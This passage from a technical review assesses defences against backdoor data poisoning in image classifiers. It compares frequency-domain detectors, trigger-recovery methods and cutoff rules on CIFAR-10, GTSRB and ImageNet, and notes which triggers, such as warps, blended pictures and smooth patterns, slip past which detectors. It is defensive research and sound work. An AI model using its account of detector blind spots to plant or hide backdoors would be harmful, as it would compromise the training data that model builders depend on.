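|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 100% → 0.7% | 100% | 100% → 0.2% |
| Blended picture | 90.7% | 93.5% → 33.7% | 93.6% | 98.2% → 75.4% |
| Faint pattern, different in each image | 80.3% | 100% → 0.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Sinusoid, correct labels | 41.0% | 80.2% → 67.3% | 63.5% | 52.9% → 39.2% |
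| Adap-Patch | 65.3% | 100% → 98.5% | 69.2% | 53.4% → 12.2% |
| Adap-Blend | 78.0% | 84.8% → 20.5% | 79.7% | 93.9% → 55.2% |
| Warp | 6.1% | 93.9% → 86.3% | 33.9% | 70.0% → 52.0% |

The detector flagged 0.8% of unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images and 34.4% of unpoisoned GTSRB images. The CIFAR-10 rate is better than the 2.3% derived from the original paper, but the GTSRB rate is nearly three times the original 12%. A false positive rate measured on one image data set is therefore not a reliable guide to the rate on another.

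The detector worked as well against patches as Zeng and colleagues reported. With blended triggers, the final network can remain vulnerable even when the detector has a high true positive rate. On GTSRB, the detector found 93.6% of the blended images, but the attack succeeded three times out of four after retraining. On CIFAR-10, the paper illustrates this attack at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, or 150 images. If the test used the same rate, about 14 missed images were enough for the attack to succeed a third of the time.

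The sinusoid produces a conspicuous peak in the DCT, but the detector found fewer than half of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10. None of the five stand-ins used in training concentrates its energy around one frequency, so the network was never trained to flag such a peak. A simple check for isolated peaks might detect this trigger better than a trained classifier.

The detector did worse than chance on the warp. It flagged 6.1% of the warped poison and 10.8% of the images counted as clean on CIFAR-10, and 33.9% and 40.7% on GTSRB. The detection rate is probably low because warping also smooths the image, and a detector trained to flag excess detail will rate a slightly soft image as especially clean. The extra false alarms may come from the correctly labelled, randomly distorted images that this attack also adds to the training set.

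### Smooth triggers

Zeng and colleagues also tested the detector on images with smooth triggers, which lack the excess high frequencies it had learned to detect.

On GTSRB, the original detector found 55.3% of these images, and its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.664. If the test had equal numbers of clean and triggered images, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 11%, so the detector did better than chance but much worse than usual. For CIFAR-10, the paper reports no detection rate before retraining.

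They then trained the detector further on smooth examples, and the results depended heavily on which example they chose. After training on one simple smooth pattern, the CIFAR-10 detector recognised that pattern with 95.7% accuracy but failed on others. After training on the strongest smooth trigger they had, it reached 82.5% accuracy on that trigger and detected an average of 89.4% of the images with other smooth patterns, none of which it had seen.

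They explain this by where the images lie in the detector's last layer. Images with the strongest smooth trigger were closer to the clean images than images with any other smooth pattern. A boundary that excludes this nearest group also excludes the groups further out, but a boundary fitted to a distant group can leave nearer ones on the clean side.

| Data set | Attack success, no defence | After rejecting flagged inputs, original detector | After rejecting flagged inputs, retrained detector | With training-set removal as well |
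|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.3% | not reported | 19.7% | 18.0% |
| GTSRB | 97.9% | 41.0% | 13.3% | 13.0% |

On GTSRB, retraining raised the true positive rate from 55.3% to 85.5%, while the false positive rate implied by the F1 score rose only slightly, to about 13%. On CIFAR-10, the false positive rate may have risen more. If the attack's remaining 19.7% success rate reflects the triggered images that the detector missed, the detector caught about 80% of triggered images. Its 82.5% accuracy would then imply that it flagged roughly 15% of clean images, compared with 2.3% for the original detector on ordinary triggers.

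The last column matters most to someone screening a training set. Removing flagged images lowered the success rate only slightly, by less than two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter of a point on GTSRB. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from rejecting triggered inputs after training. Ten percent of the whole set was poisoned, so a detector that missed a fifth of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10 would leave about 1,000 of them, more than enough to plant a backdoor.

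### FREAK and the frequencies a network uses

An image with a natural-looking spectrum may still make a backdoored network behave unusually. Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Don't FREAK Out*, therefore examine the trained network's response to an image as well as the image. Their detector, FREAK, measures which frequencies the network's decision depends on. For an image x, it computes

∂f_c(x) / ∂|F(x)|

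where F(x) is the Fourier transform of the image and f_c is the network's score for the class it predicts. A large value at some frequency means that a slight change in the strength of that wave, with its phase held fixed, would change the score a lot.

The detector then works as follows:

1. For each image, mark the 5,000 frequencies with the largest values. On ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide, that is about a tenth of the grid of frequencies.
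2. Average these maps over 32 clean images to get a reference map.
3. For another 128 clean images, measure how far each map lies from the reference. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to rearrange one distribution into the other, computed after adding up the marks in small blocks of frequencies.
4. Fit a normal distribution to the 128 distances and calculate the log-likelihood of each one.
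5. Flag a new image if its log-likelihood is more than one standard deviation from the clean average.

Hammoud and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on poisoned ImageNet data and tested the detector on 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images. (The paper gives the poisoning rate as 5% in one place and 10% in another.)

| Trigger | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan (selected middle and high frequencies) | 100% | 1.4% |
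| CYO (selected frequencies) | 99.3% | 1.6% |
| Patch | 96.6% | 2.7% |
| FIBA (low frequencies) | 90.2% | 5.3% |
| Sinusoid | 84.5% | 4.7% |
| Blended picture | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Warp | 2.3% | 2.0% |

If the distances followed a one-dimensional normal distribution, the rule in step 5 would flag about 12% of clean images. The much lower rates in the table suggest that a few extreme distances among the clean images inflated the standard deviation. A different set of 128 images could therefore give a noticeably different cutoff.

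According to Hammoud and colleagues, the drop for the low-frequency trigger occurs because an ordinary network already relies on low frequencies, so a trigger there changes the map less. They attribute the good result for the sinusoid to its high frequency, although the stripes in the original attack by Barni and colleagues are broad and soft. The concentration of the trigger's energy in a few coefficients may explain the result better.

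The paper says it will explain the two failures but does not, though the properties of the triggers suggest a reason for each. A blended photograph has roughly the same spectrum as any other photograph, so a network can recognise it from the same frequencies it uses for birds and aeroplanes. The map of important frequencies then barely changes, even though the decision does. A warp mainly changes phases, while FREAK measures sensitivity only to magnitudes. A network could therefore base its whole decision on the altered phases without FREAK detecting this, which would be consistent with the 2.3% detection rate being almost the same as the false positive rate.

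Unlike the 2021 detector, FREAK also requires the defender to first train a network on the suspect data, and that network must have learned the backdoor. It needs 160 clean images too, far fewer than the tens of thousands used to train the DCT detector. In a later test on CIFAR-10 with the same number of clean images, *Checkerboard* reports that FREAK had a true positive rate of 49% and a false positive rate of 14% against that paper's own trigger. The log-likelihoods of clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily.

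### Frequency methods from 2025 and 2026

The two detectors are now mainly of historical interest. When Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors in 2026, none of the eight analyzed image spectra. SCR found nearly all of the blended and warped images, the two kinds that FREAK missed, although the tests of SCR and FREAK also differed in other ways.

Newer defences still use frequency transforms, though several apply them to something other than the image. The one most similar to FREAK is *Lite-BD* (2026), which filters suspicious inputs to a model that the defender can query but not inspect. If an initial round of image transformations does not change the predicted label, *Lite-BD* divides the image's Fourier spectrum into rings and removes one ring at a time. A change in the label suggests that the removed ring contained the trigger.

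A defender could run the same test on training images, using a network trained on the suspect data. If removing one ring changed the network's prediction from "bird" to "aeroplane", the image would be worth inspecting. The test works better on a ripple confined to a narrow band than on the white square, which would survive the removal of any single ring because its energy is spread over many. The test also relies on the prediction changing, and the network would probably still classify a correctly labelled striped bird as a bird without its stripes.

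*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* (2025) presents Telltale, a method that examines the spectrum of a training trajectory, the record of how a quantity changes during training. According to a summary by Security Boulevard (2026), its detection accuracy was at least 95.52% in all tests, without any clean reference data. The method also works on audio and text, where an image spectrum would not be useful. Its results don't show whether a trigger is visible in the DCT of an image.

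Other methods transform gradients, which describe how training would change a network's weights. *ProtegoFed* (2026) discusses this approach for language models. The defender computes a gradient for each training example, applies a two-dimensional DCT and clusters the transformed gradients to separate clean from poisoned examples. Like the image detectors, this can produce a list of suspect examples, but calculating and transforming a separate gradient for every example takes a lot of compute in a large model.

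Two more methods apply the DCT to model updates from participants who train a network together. *ZORRO* (2025) is designed for split learning, in which the participants and a server each hold part of the network. It examines a triangle of low-frequency coefficients, about an eighth of the total, on the assumption that a backdoor's systematic effects gather there. *TASER* (2026), designed for federated learning, is based on the expectation that an attacker who avoids both ends of the spectrum will leave an unusual concentration of energy in the middle. It filters out components that matter little to the main task.

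These two methods use the same transform as Zeng and colleagues, but the reasoning about photographs does not apply to network weights. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other because they usually show the same object, while neighbouring weights have no such relationship. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged but rearranges its weights, and so changes which parts of an update count as low or high frequency.

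## Recovering a trigger's shape and position

Once a feature-based detector has produced a list of suspect images, the defender can search their pixels for the trigger itself. Even an imperfect list makes this much easier if most of its images carry the trigger. In the running example, only one in 21 of all the bird images does.

### Averaging the suspects

If the trigger stays in one place, the defender can recover it in four steps:

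1. Remove broad light and shade from each image, for instance by setting its 16 lowest-frequency DCT coefficients to zero and inverting the transform. This leaves a residual rᵢ.
2. Average the residuals of the m suspects, pixel by pixel.
3. Average the residuals of the n images in the class that are not on the list, and subtract this from the first average.
4. Look for places where the difference is much larger than its standard error.

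If a share p of the suspects and a share q of the other images carry the trigger, the difference is about (p − q)δ, where δ is what remains of the trigger after step 1. Its standard error at each pixel is

σ √(1/m + 1/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of one residual.

Suppose the background's standard deviation, σ, is 0.125, half the value for unprocessed photographs. The square in the corner keeps 65% of its energy after step 1, so its average height falls from 0.5 to about 0.325. In one image, that is only 2.6σ, and many ordinary edges are as strong. Averaging m images divides σ by √m, reducing it to 0.063 for four images, 0.025 for 25 and 0.0125 for 100. If 80 of 100 suspect images contain the square, it appears in the difference at a height of about 0.25, or 20 standard errors.

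The DCT suits step 1 better than a low-rank approximation. It removes the same waves from every image, so a fixed addition leaves the same trace each time. The SVD adapts to each image, so it may remove most of the square from one and little from the next. It can also produce ghost patches.

The √m rule applies only to content that is unrelated from one image to the next. The stamped aeroplanes are mostly horizontal and near the centre, so their average may show a blurred fuselage that more averaging won't remove. Subtracting the average of ordinary aeroplanes would cancel this blur, but subtracting the average of the birds would leave it in place. It therefore helps to compare the suspects with the class they look like as well as the class they are labelled as.

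How the defender chose the suspects can also create a false pattern. If the defender ranks 5,000 clean images by their residual at one pixel and takes the top 100, those images will average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean there. With σ at 0.125, this is a bright spot of 0.30, almost as strong as the real square. Choosing suspects by their features avoids most of this problem. A defender who chose them by pixels can search for the pattern in one part of the image and check whether the same suspects share anything elsewhere.

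### Aligning a pattern that moves

A patch that changes position has to be aligned before averaging. The usual tool is cross-correlation, which slides one residual over another and measures how well they match at each shift d:

c(d) = Σ r₁(p) r₂(p + d)

where the sum runs over all pixels p. The best match should occur at the shift that places one copy of the patch on top of the other. Software can compute every shift at once by multiplying the Fourier transform of one residual by the complex conjugate of the other's and inverting the result.

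A single pair of images is barely enough to recover the white square. Away from the corners, the square keeps about 86% of its energy after step 1, so two copies in grey images contribute about 1.9 to the correct match. The rest of the two images adds random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the largest accidental match among the 1,024 possible shifts is typically about 1.6. Real photographs are harder because two long straight edges can match better than two small squares.

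The defender can improve on this by cutting out the region where the best pairs agree and using it as a template. The defender slides the template over every suspect image to estimate the trigger's position in each, then averages the aligned regions to get a cleaner template for the next round.

However, this procedure will find an apparent trigger even in clean images. Among about 900 positions in pure noise, the best match to a flat 3×3 template is about three standard deviations above average. Averaging those matches produces a false square about 0.12 high, compared with about 0.43 for a real one. The defender should therefore make the template from half of the suspect images, test it on the other half, and run the same search on images not under suspicion.

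Warps are out of reach of both methods, since no shift makes two warped images share a pattern.

### From frequencies back to pixels

A defender who has used the DCT to find an unusual group of images can recover a picture from the coefficients only if they still have their signs. Removing the low frequencies, averaging the signed coefficients, and inverting the average gives the same picture as averaging the residuals.

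Recovering a trigger's shape and position requires the signs of the coefficients as well as their magnitudes. A 32×32 image has 1,023 coefficients besides its average brightness, so there are 2^1,023 ways to choose their signs. The values of the other coefficients offer little help in choosing a sign because plus and minus are equally likely, as Tsutake, Takahashi and Fujii (2024) explain in *An Efficient Compression Method for Sign Information of DCT Coefficients*. They recover the signs by solving an optimisation problem similar to recovering lost Fourier phases. *Fast Sign Retrieval via Sub-band Convolution* (2025) addresses the same problem for the small blocks used in image compression. Both methods are designed to make files smaller, and neither paper tests recovering a trigger from an average of magnitudes.

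Making every sign positive produces a bright spot in the top left corner, wherever the trigger was, because all the cosine waves are positive at the first pixel and add up there.

The opposite experiment shows how much the signs contain. Hou, Harel and Koch, in *Image Signature*, discard the magnitudes and keep only the signs. *Signature Activation* (2023) uses the same idea, which for an image x gives the map

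M = g ∗ (IDCT[sign(DCT(x))])²

where IDCT is the inverse transform and g ∗ means a slight blur. The map highlights the foreground if the foreground occupies few pixels and the background needs few cosine waves. A white square on an empty sky meets both conditions, while one among leaves does not. *Signature Activation* applies the formula to a network's last convolutional layer, where each channel is still a coarse map of the image. This could give a rough position that is no longer available once the network has averaged those maps into features.

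### Smaller blocks and wavelets

Dividing the image into blocks and transforming each one separately gives the trigger's position directly. A 32×32 image contains 16 blocks of 8×8 pixels, and a patch inside one block changes only that block's 64 coefficients. The table shows how the block size affects the result for the white square in the corner.

| Block size | Blocks in the image | Frequencies in each direction | Typical coefficient of the square in its block |
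|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 1 | 32 | 0.047 |
| 16×16 | 4 | 16 | 0.094 |
| 8×8 | 16 | 8 | 0.19 |
| 4×4 | 64 | 4 | 0.38 |

The number of blocks times the number of coefficients per block is always 1,024, so smaller blocks give a finer position but a coarser frequency resolution. In an 8×8 block, neighbouring coefficients are four times as far apart in frequency as in a transform of the whole image. However, the square's typical coefficient is four times as large, while the photograph's own high-frequency coefficients stay about the same size, so the square stands out more.

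Stripes have the opposite problem. A wave that produces a single coefficient of 1.5 in a transform of the whole image produces about 0.38 in each of 16 blocks, which makes it harder to tell from ordinary texture. No transform can avoid this trade-off between position and frequency. For a continuous signal, the exact limit is σₓσ_f ≥ 1/(4π), where σₓ and σ_f are the signal's spreads in position and frequency.

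A 3×3 square at a random position falls entirely inside one 8×8 block only 64% of the time and is otherwise split between two or four blocks. Repeating the transform with the grid shifted by four pixels solves this. If the defender keeps only magnitudes, the mirror ambiguity remains, but only within the block, where it amounts to a few pixels.

Wavelets use short windows for fine detail and long ones for broad shapes. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, compares the averages of adjacent squares, starting with single pixels, then 2×2 blocks, then 4×4 blocks and so on. The white square in the corner changes only 18 of the 1,024 Haar coefficients, whereas it changes nearly all the DCT coefficients. Two of the changed coefficients at the finest scale are 0.5, against a clean background of very roughly 0.2 at that scale. In the whole-image DCT, the square's most conspicuous coefficient was about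 half its background.

This advantage depends on the trigger, because a few Haar wavelets can represent a sharp, square patch well, but a smooth ripple requires many. The wavelet coefficients also change when a patch moves by one pixel, so a defender searching for a moving patch should again try several shifts of the grid.

### The log-spectrum residual

The log-spectrum residual is a way to find an unusual region in a single image without choosing a block size. Hou and Zhang (2007), in *Saliency Detection*, introduced it to predict which parts of a picture attract attention. Li, Levine and colleagues (2011), in *Saliency Detection Based on Frequency and Spatial Domain Analysis*, set out the calculation. Let A(u,v) be the Fourier magnitudes of the image, P(u,v) their phases and L = log A. Then

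R = L − h ∗ L

S = g ∗ |F⁻¹[exp(R + iP)]|²

where h averages each value with its neighbours, F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and g blurs the result. Bright areas of the map S are the candidates.

The spectra of photographs fall off fairly smoothly, so L is close to its local average, R is close to zero and exp(R) is close to one. The calculation therefore gives all the waves similar strengths without changing their phases. A wave's phase determines where its crests are. For a small bright dot, all the waves have a crest at the dot's position, so they add up there and largely cancel elsewhere.

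The map depends almost entirely on the phases. When Li and colleagues replaced R with random noise that had the same average and maximum, the map hardly changed. They conclude that the method acts much like a gradient operator, which highlights edges and texture, and that it works only for small regions on uncluttered backgrounds. A bird's feathers or a printed sign could therefore stand out more than a trigger. A defender who tries the method should compare it with an ordinary edge map, which may do just as well.

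For larger regions, the map tends to show the outline and leave the middle dark, as *Frequency-tuned Salient Region Detection* (Achanta, Hemami and colleagues) points out. The map fails differently on periodic stripes. Their narrow peak in the spectrum remains after the local average is subtracted, but the stripes cover the whole image, so there is no single place to highlight.

The short program on the project page *Spectral Residual* has two further drawbacks for this task. It converts the image to grey, which can erase a trigger that differs from its surroundings only in colour. It also resizes every image to 64×64 pixels, which shrinks a 3×3 patch in a 224-pixel photograph to less than one pixel. The page lists some test patterns in which the method misses the odd item out. It describes these failures as encouraging because early human vision misses them too, but in data-set screening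 such failures mean missed triggers.

No published study appears to have tested the log-spectrum residual on backdoor triggers. It might find a white square on a plain sky, but there are no detection rates to support using it on a whole class.

### What each representation can show

The table summarises what a defender can expect to learn from each representation. Each cell gives presence, shape and position, in that order. "Whole" means the trigger covers the image, so there is no position to find. "Class pixels" includes the average image and the principal components. The two DCT columns describe averages over a list of suspect images. The entries are judgements based on the calculations and experiments in this and the preceding sections, and a strong or weak version of a trigger could change them.

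| Trigger | Single-image SVD | Class pixels | Features | Whole-image DCT magnitudes | Signed or block DCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | weak, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | yes, no, no | weak, partly, mirrored | yes, yes, yes |
| Moving patch | weak, yes, yes | no, no, no | yes, no, no | weak, partly, no | yes, yes, yes (after alignment) |
| Fixed blended picture | no, no, whole | weak, yes, whole | yes, no, whole | weak, no, whole | yes, yes, whole |
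| Stripes | weak, yes, whole | yes, yes, whole | varies, no, whole | yes, partly, whole | yes, yes, whole |
| Faint pattern, different in each image | no, no, whole | no, no, whole | usually, no, whole | often, no, whole | no, no, whole |
| Warp | no, no, whole | no, no, whole | varies, no, whole | weak, no, whole | no, no, whole |

The blended picture is hard to see in the coefficients' magnitudes but easy to recover from their signed values. At a blending weight of 0.2, each image is 80% original photograph and 20% attacker's picture, so the magnitudes mostly reflect the photograph. Averaging the signed coefficients of 100 suspect images reduces the photographs' contribution from 80% to about 8%, because their signs vary from image to image and mostly cancel. The attacker's picture has the same signs in every image, so its contribution stays at 20%.

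Coefficient magnitudes show the direction and spacing of stripes but not where the bright ones fall, so they only partly recover a striped trigger. Faint patterns that differ in each image add some fine detail that a trained detector can find, but averaging the signed coefficients across images cancels the patterns out.

The "yes" entries under features are less certain than they look. Tajalli and colleagues measured how far ten attacks separate triggered from clean images inside a network. The separation was large for patches and blended pictures but small for attacks designed to blend in with clean features. The attacks ranked similarly in two convolutional networks (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), but these rankings agreed much less with the ranking in a vision transformer (0.35). The transformer results are harder to interpret because some attacks barely worked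 on it.

The features column gives no shape or position because little spatial information remains at the final layer, as *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* notes.

### Adding the pattern to clean images

A pattern that many suspect images share could be a trigger, a watermark or a photo agency's logo. To help tell these apart, the defender can add the pattern to clean images from other classes and count how many of the altered images a network trained on the suspect data assigns to the suspected target class. In the running example, pasting the recovered square onto new photographs of aeroplanes should make the network label most of them "birds".

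SentiNet (2018) automates this test. It marks the regions that most influence a network's prediction, pastes each one onto benign images and confirms a backdoor if enough predictions change, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). Abbasi and colleagues note that the test depends on a compact trigger that works on any image, so it often misses blended, distributed or image-specific triggers.

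Ordinary content can also pass the test. A large picture of a bird's head pasted onto an aeroplane may well produce the label "bird". The defender needs controls, such as a grey square of the same size, the suspected trigger with its pixels shuffled, and pieces of real bird pictures. If a nine-pixel square changes most predictions and the controls change almost none, that is strong evidence of a backdoor.

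Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *BEAGLE*, go further and use the network to improve the recovered pattern. They start from ten triggered images, which may carry the patch in different places, and split each into a clean picture x and a trigger t. For a patch, they write the stamped image as

x(1 − m) + tm

where the mask m is 1 where the trigger replaces the picture and 0 where it leaves the picture alone. The method then adjusts x, t and m until four conditions hold as nearly as possible:

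- The network assigns x to its original class.
- The network assigns x with the trigger to the target class.
- The trigger has the same effect on a separate set of clean images.
- Putting x and t back together gives the original suspect.

A solid patch has m = 1, so subtraction cannot recover the pixels beneath it. An image generator trained on ordinary photographs fills them in. For triggers that change the whole image, the method models each new pixel as a weighted sum of the 3×3 pixels around its old position, which can approximate a filter or a warp.

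The recovered triggers had an attack success rate of 96%, compared with 45% for those from Februus, an earlier method that cuts out the influential region and paints over it. The network classified all of the cleaned images correctly, compared with 38% for Februus. However, the defender needs 100 clean images, a suitable image generator, and the original and target classes of the suspects. The method was also designed for images caught attacking a finished network, so it would probably give worse results on a list of training suspects with many false alarms.

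A recovered pattern can also fool a network without resembling the attacker's trigger. *BEAGLE* guided a search for warp triggers on CIFAR-10 without triggered images from the networks under test. The patterns it found had an average success rate of 94% on backdoored networks but 80% on clean ones. A flexible change to the whole image can exploit weaknesses that any network has. For patches that vary in position and appearance, the average was 100% on backdoored networks and 19% on clean ones. Testing a candidate pattern on a network trained on other data is therefore a valuable control, particularly if the defender used the suspect network to find the pattern.

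*CEPA* (2024) reconstructs a patch trigger by optimisation and averages the result over many images. The estimate looked different from the real patch but was in the same place, the lower right of the image. A defender can use the network to locate the trigger, then average the suspect images to see what it looks like.

### Removing one region at a time

The reverse test removes the candidate trigger from a suspect image. If covering the white square with the surrounding colours changes the prediction from "bird" to "aeroplane", the square probably caused the original prediction. The test works poorly on poisoned images that are correctly labelled, because removing the trigger may not change the prediction.

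A defender who has no candidate region for the trigger can test regions one at a time. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, which does this using only the network's predictions. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the image into regions, and TRIM skips any that cover more than a quarter of the image, since those are likely to be the main object or the background. It fills in each remaining region separately and marks those whose removal changes the prediction. It then repairs all the marked regions together.

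On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average attack success rate over five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average success rate fell from 78.5% to 5.1%. The 78.5% average is low partly because one of the five attacks succeeded only 10.5% of the time before the defence.

Triggers that differ from image to image were the hardest, with 16.3% of attacks still succeeding. Two triggers in one image can also defeat the test in principle, because the remaining trigger still produces the target label when either one is removed. But TRIM reduced the success rate of such an attack from 91.6% to 3.5%, perhaps because one trigger was often stronger than the other.

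These figures measure how often the repaired image escapes the attack, not how closely the marked region matches the trigger. When the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image, TRIM reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 6.1%, although no region under a quarter of the image could contain the whole trigger. Repairing a few regions can evidently stop a trigger from working even if those regions don't show its full shape.

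For a training set, the marked regions are most useful when compared across images. A single region that changes a prediction could be an ordinary feature, such as a beak or a wing. If the regions from most suspect images overlap in the same corner, or look alike after alignment, they are much more likely to show a trigger.

### Removing one frequency band at a time

Stripes and smooth patterns aren't confined to a region that can be removed, but they can be targeted by frequency. *Lite-BD* first shrinks the image and uses a neural network to restore its original size, which tends to destroy small or precisely placed details. It goes on to remove rings of the Fourier spectrum only if the predicted label stays the same. When there are several rings whose removal would change the label, it chooses the one with the highest frequency, because removing that ring damages the picture least.

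With both stages, the average attack success rate over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.9% to 7.2%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 93.3% to 88.2%. The defence was less effective on traffic signs, where attack success fell from 87.6% to 20.0%.

The results for the separate stages better indicate where each trigger lies. The table gives attack success rates from a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per attack.

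| Trigger | No defence | Resizing only | Band removal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 patch | 100% | 4.0% | 98.2% | 1.7% |
| Blended picture | 99.9% | 3.8% | 84.2% | 1.4% |
| Warp | 100% | 6.6% | 98.2% | 4.3% |
| Sinusoid | 99.9% | 95.3% | 3.2% | 22.6% |
| Smooth pattern | 99.7% | 94.4% | 21.1% | 11.1% |

Removing single bands had almost no effect on the patch or the warp. But it worked well on the sinusoid and fairly well on the smooth pattern, a trigger from Zeng and colleagues that their own detector often missed. The network's response can therefore reveal a low-frequency trigger that doesn't stand out in the image's spectrum.

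For the sinusoid, band removal worked better alone than after resizing. The paper does not explain this, but resizing may alter the stripes or change some labels before the band search begins. Someone investigating suspect images, rather than protecting a live system, can test resizing and band removal separately on the original files.

A changed label is again only a clue, because removing a band can also make a network misread a clean photograph. A consistent change across many suspects is stronger evidence. If removing the same ring changes the label of most suspects from "bird" to "aeroplane", but does so for few other bird images, the defender can keep only that ring of the spectrum, with its phases intact, and invert the transform. Averaging the results should then show the stripes.

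## Setting thresholds, removing images and judging a clean result

To turn a detector's scores into a list of suspect images, the defender has to pick a cutoff. The best cutoff depends on how much of the data is poisoned, which the defender does not know.

### Precision when poison is rare

Precision is the share of flagged images that really are poisoned. If a fraction ε of the whole set carries the trigger and the detector has a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F, the precision is

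εT / [εT + (1 − ε)F]

Zeng and colleagues' DCT detector flagged 90.5% of CIFAR-10 images with white squares and wrongly flagged 2.3% of clean images. The table applies those rates to a training set of 50,000 images.

| Poisoned images | Found | Missed | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | about 450 | about 50 | about 1,140 | 28% |
| 50 (0.1%) | about 45 | about 5 | about 1,150 | 4% |

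For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate could be at most about 0.9% in the first case and 0.09% in the second.

Low precision does little harm if the defender only wants to clean the data, because losing 1,140 of 49,500 clean photographs barely affects training. It matters much more if the defender wants to accuse a supplier of tampering.

Counting the flagged images in each class helps, because poisoned images usually share a label, while false alarms may not. If the false alarms are spread evenly over ten classes, each class has about 115. With 500 poisoned images, the target class has about 565 flags, and 80% of them are correct. With 50 poisoned images, it has about 160 flags, and 28% are correct. Those 45 extra flags are about four standard deviations above the average for the other classes, if the classes differ only by chance. But some classes contain more fine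 detail than others, so a frequency detector's false alarms probably vary more between classes than chance alone would predict.

### Three kinds of cutoff

The simplest rules, such as the 1.5ε rule of Tran and colleagues, remove a fixed share of every class, even if the data is clean. This also limits how much poison they can remove. If half of a class is poisoned, removing its highest-scoring tenth removes at most a fifth of the poison.

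A cutoff based on clean reference images does not require a guess about the poisoning rate. SCR, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses a cutoff meant to give a false positive rate of 1%, or about 50 bird images wrongly flagged in a class of 5,000. The cutoff gives the intended rate only if clean training images and reference images have the same distribution of scores. In SCR they do not, because the method fits its direction to the training images. Fitting the direction on one half of a class and scoring the other half might reduce the resulting false alarms.

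Screening whole classes before individual images avoids most of these false alarms. But if the screen misses the target class, all the poisoned images stay in the training set, because the second step never checks them.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), who developed Telltale, compared several methods on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10. The table adds results for other rules.

| Rule | Share of the clean set flagged |
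|---|---|
| Fixed share of each class, assuming 250 poisoned images | 7.5% |
| Telltale's features, always split into two clusters by k-means | 51% |
| Two clusters per class, ignoring the smaller if it exceeds 35% | 0% in three runs, 3.0% and 3.5% in two others |
| ASSET, which contrasts the suspect data with clean references | 37% |
| Confusion training | 6.6% |
| Telltale with its usual clustering | 1.2% |
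| SCR with its class screen | 0% |

Telltale normally uses a clustering algorithm that can return a single cluster and treat isolated points as outliers. Even so, it flagged about 620 clean images, more than the 500 poisoned images in a set with a 1% poisoning rate. The number of flagged images therefore does not show whether a data set is poisoned. Gao and colleagues call the rate for confusion training negligible, but the defender would lose about 3,300 images.

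### Requiring two detectors to agree

Suppose two detectors each have the rates in the first example, and their errors are unrelated. With 500 poisoned images, the list of images flagged by both detectors contains about 410 poisoned images and only 26 clean ones, so its precision is 94%. The list of images flagged by at least one detector contains about 495 poisoned images and 2,250 clean ones, so its precision is 18%. The shorter list is better for working out what the trigger looks like, and the longer one is better for cleaning the data.

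Real detectors often make related errors, especially if they use the same features. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* combines two such detectors. The spectral score gives each image a rank r from 0 to 1 within its class. The clustering flag f is 1 if the image is in the smaller of its class's two clusters and that cluster is within the 35% limit, and 0 otherwise. The fused score is ½r + ½f. A stricter agreement rule flags an image only if f is 1 and r is at least 0.9.

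Tamang tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 small chest X-rays for training. The trigger was a white 3×3 square, and in the medical test the attack relabelled X-rays of pneumonia as normal. The study has 40 runs, five for each data set at each poisoning rate (0%, 1%, 5% and 10%).

| Data set | Poisoned share of whole set | Spectral AUROC | Poison found by clustering | Fused AUROC |
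|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

Fusion improved on the spectral score in every case but the last. The paper does not establish whether it also improved on clustering, because it measures the two differently.

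The agreement rule should reduce false alarms but miss some poisoned images. In the one run that the paper describes in detail, with 5% of the X-rays poisoned, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms, so the agreement rule had none to remove. It found only 145 of the poisoned images, or 61.7%.

The loss comes from the cutoff, not from disagreement between the detectors. The target class had 1,449 images, so only 145 could rank in its top tenth, and all 145 were poisoned. The same rule could find at most 36% of the poisoned images at a 10% poisoning rate, but at 1% the top tenth would be large enough to include them all.

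The rule could be more useful on clean data. In two of the five unpoisoned CIFAR-10 runs, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. If each group came from a single class, the groups made up 35% and 30% of their classes, just within the limit. Agreement would then have kept at most 500 images in each run. It kept some in both runs, but the paper does not report how many.

Combining detectors should work better when they rely on different evidence. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Yang and colleagues, confusion training found no images from two attacks, BPP and Adap-Blend, while AGPD, which examines gradients at the network's activations, found 97% of the images from both. AGPD found no images from three other attacks, but confusion training found at least 90.8% of the images from each.

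Flagging every image that either method flagged would therefore have found at least 90.8% of the poisoned images in all twelve attacks. The average false positive rate would have been at most 6.9%, though it could have reached almost 20% for one attack. Combining the methods would not have helped against FTrojan on CIFAR-100, where both found nothing and poisoned images outnumbered clean ones five to one in the target class.

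### Poisoning rates and clean data

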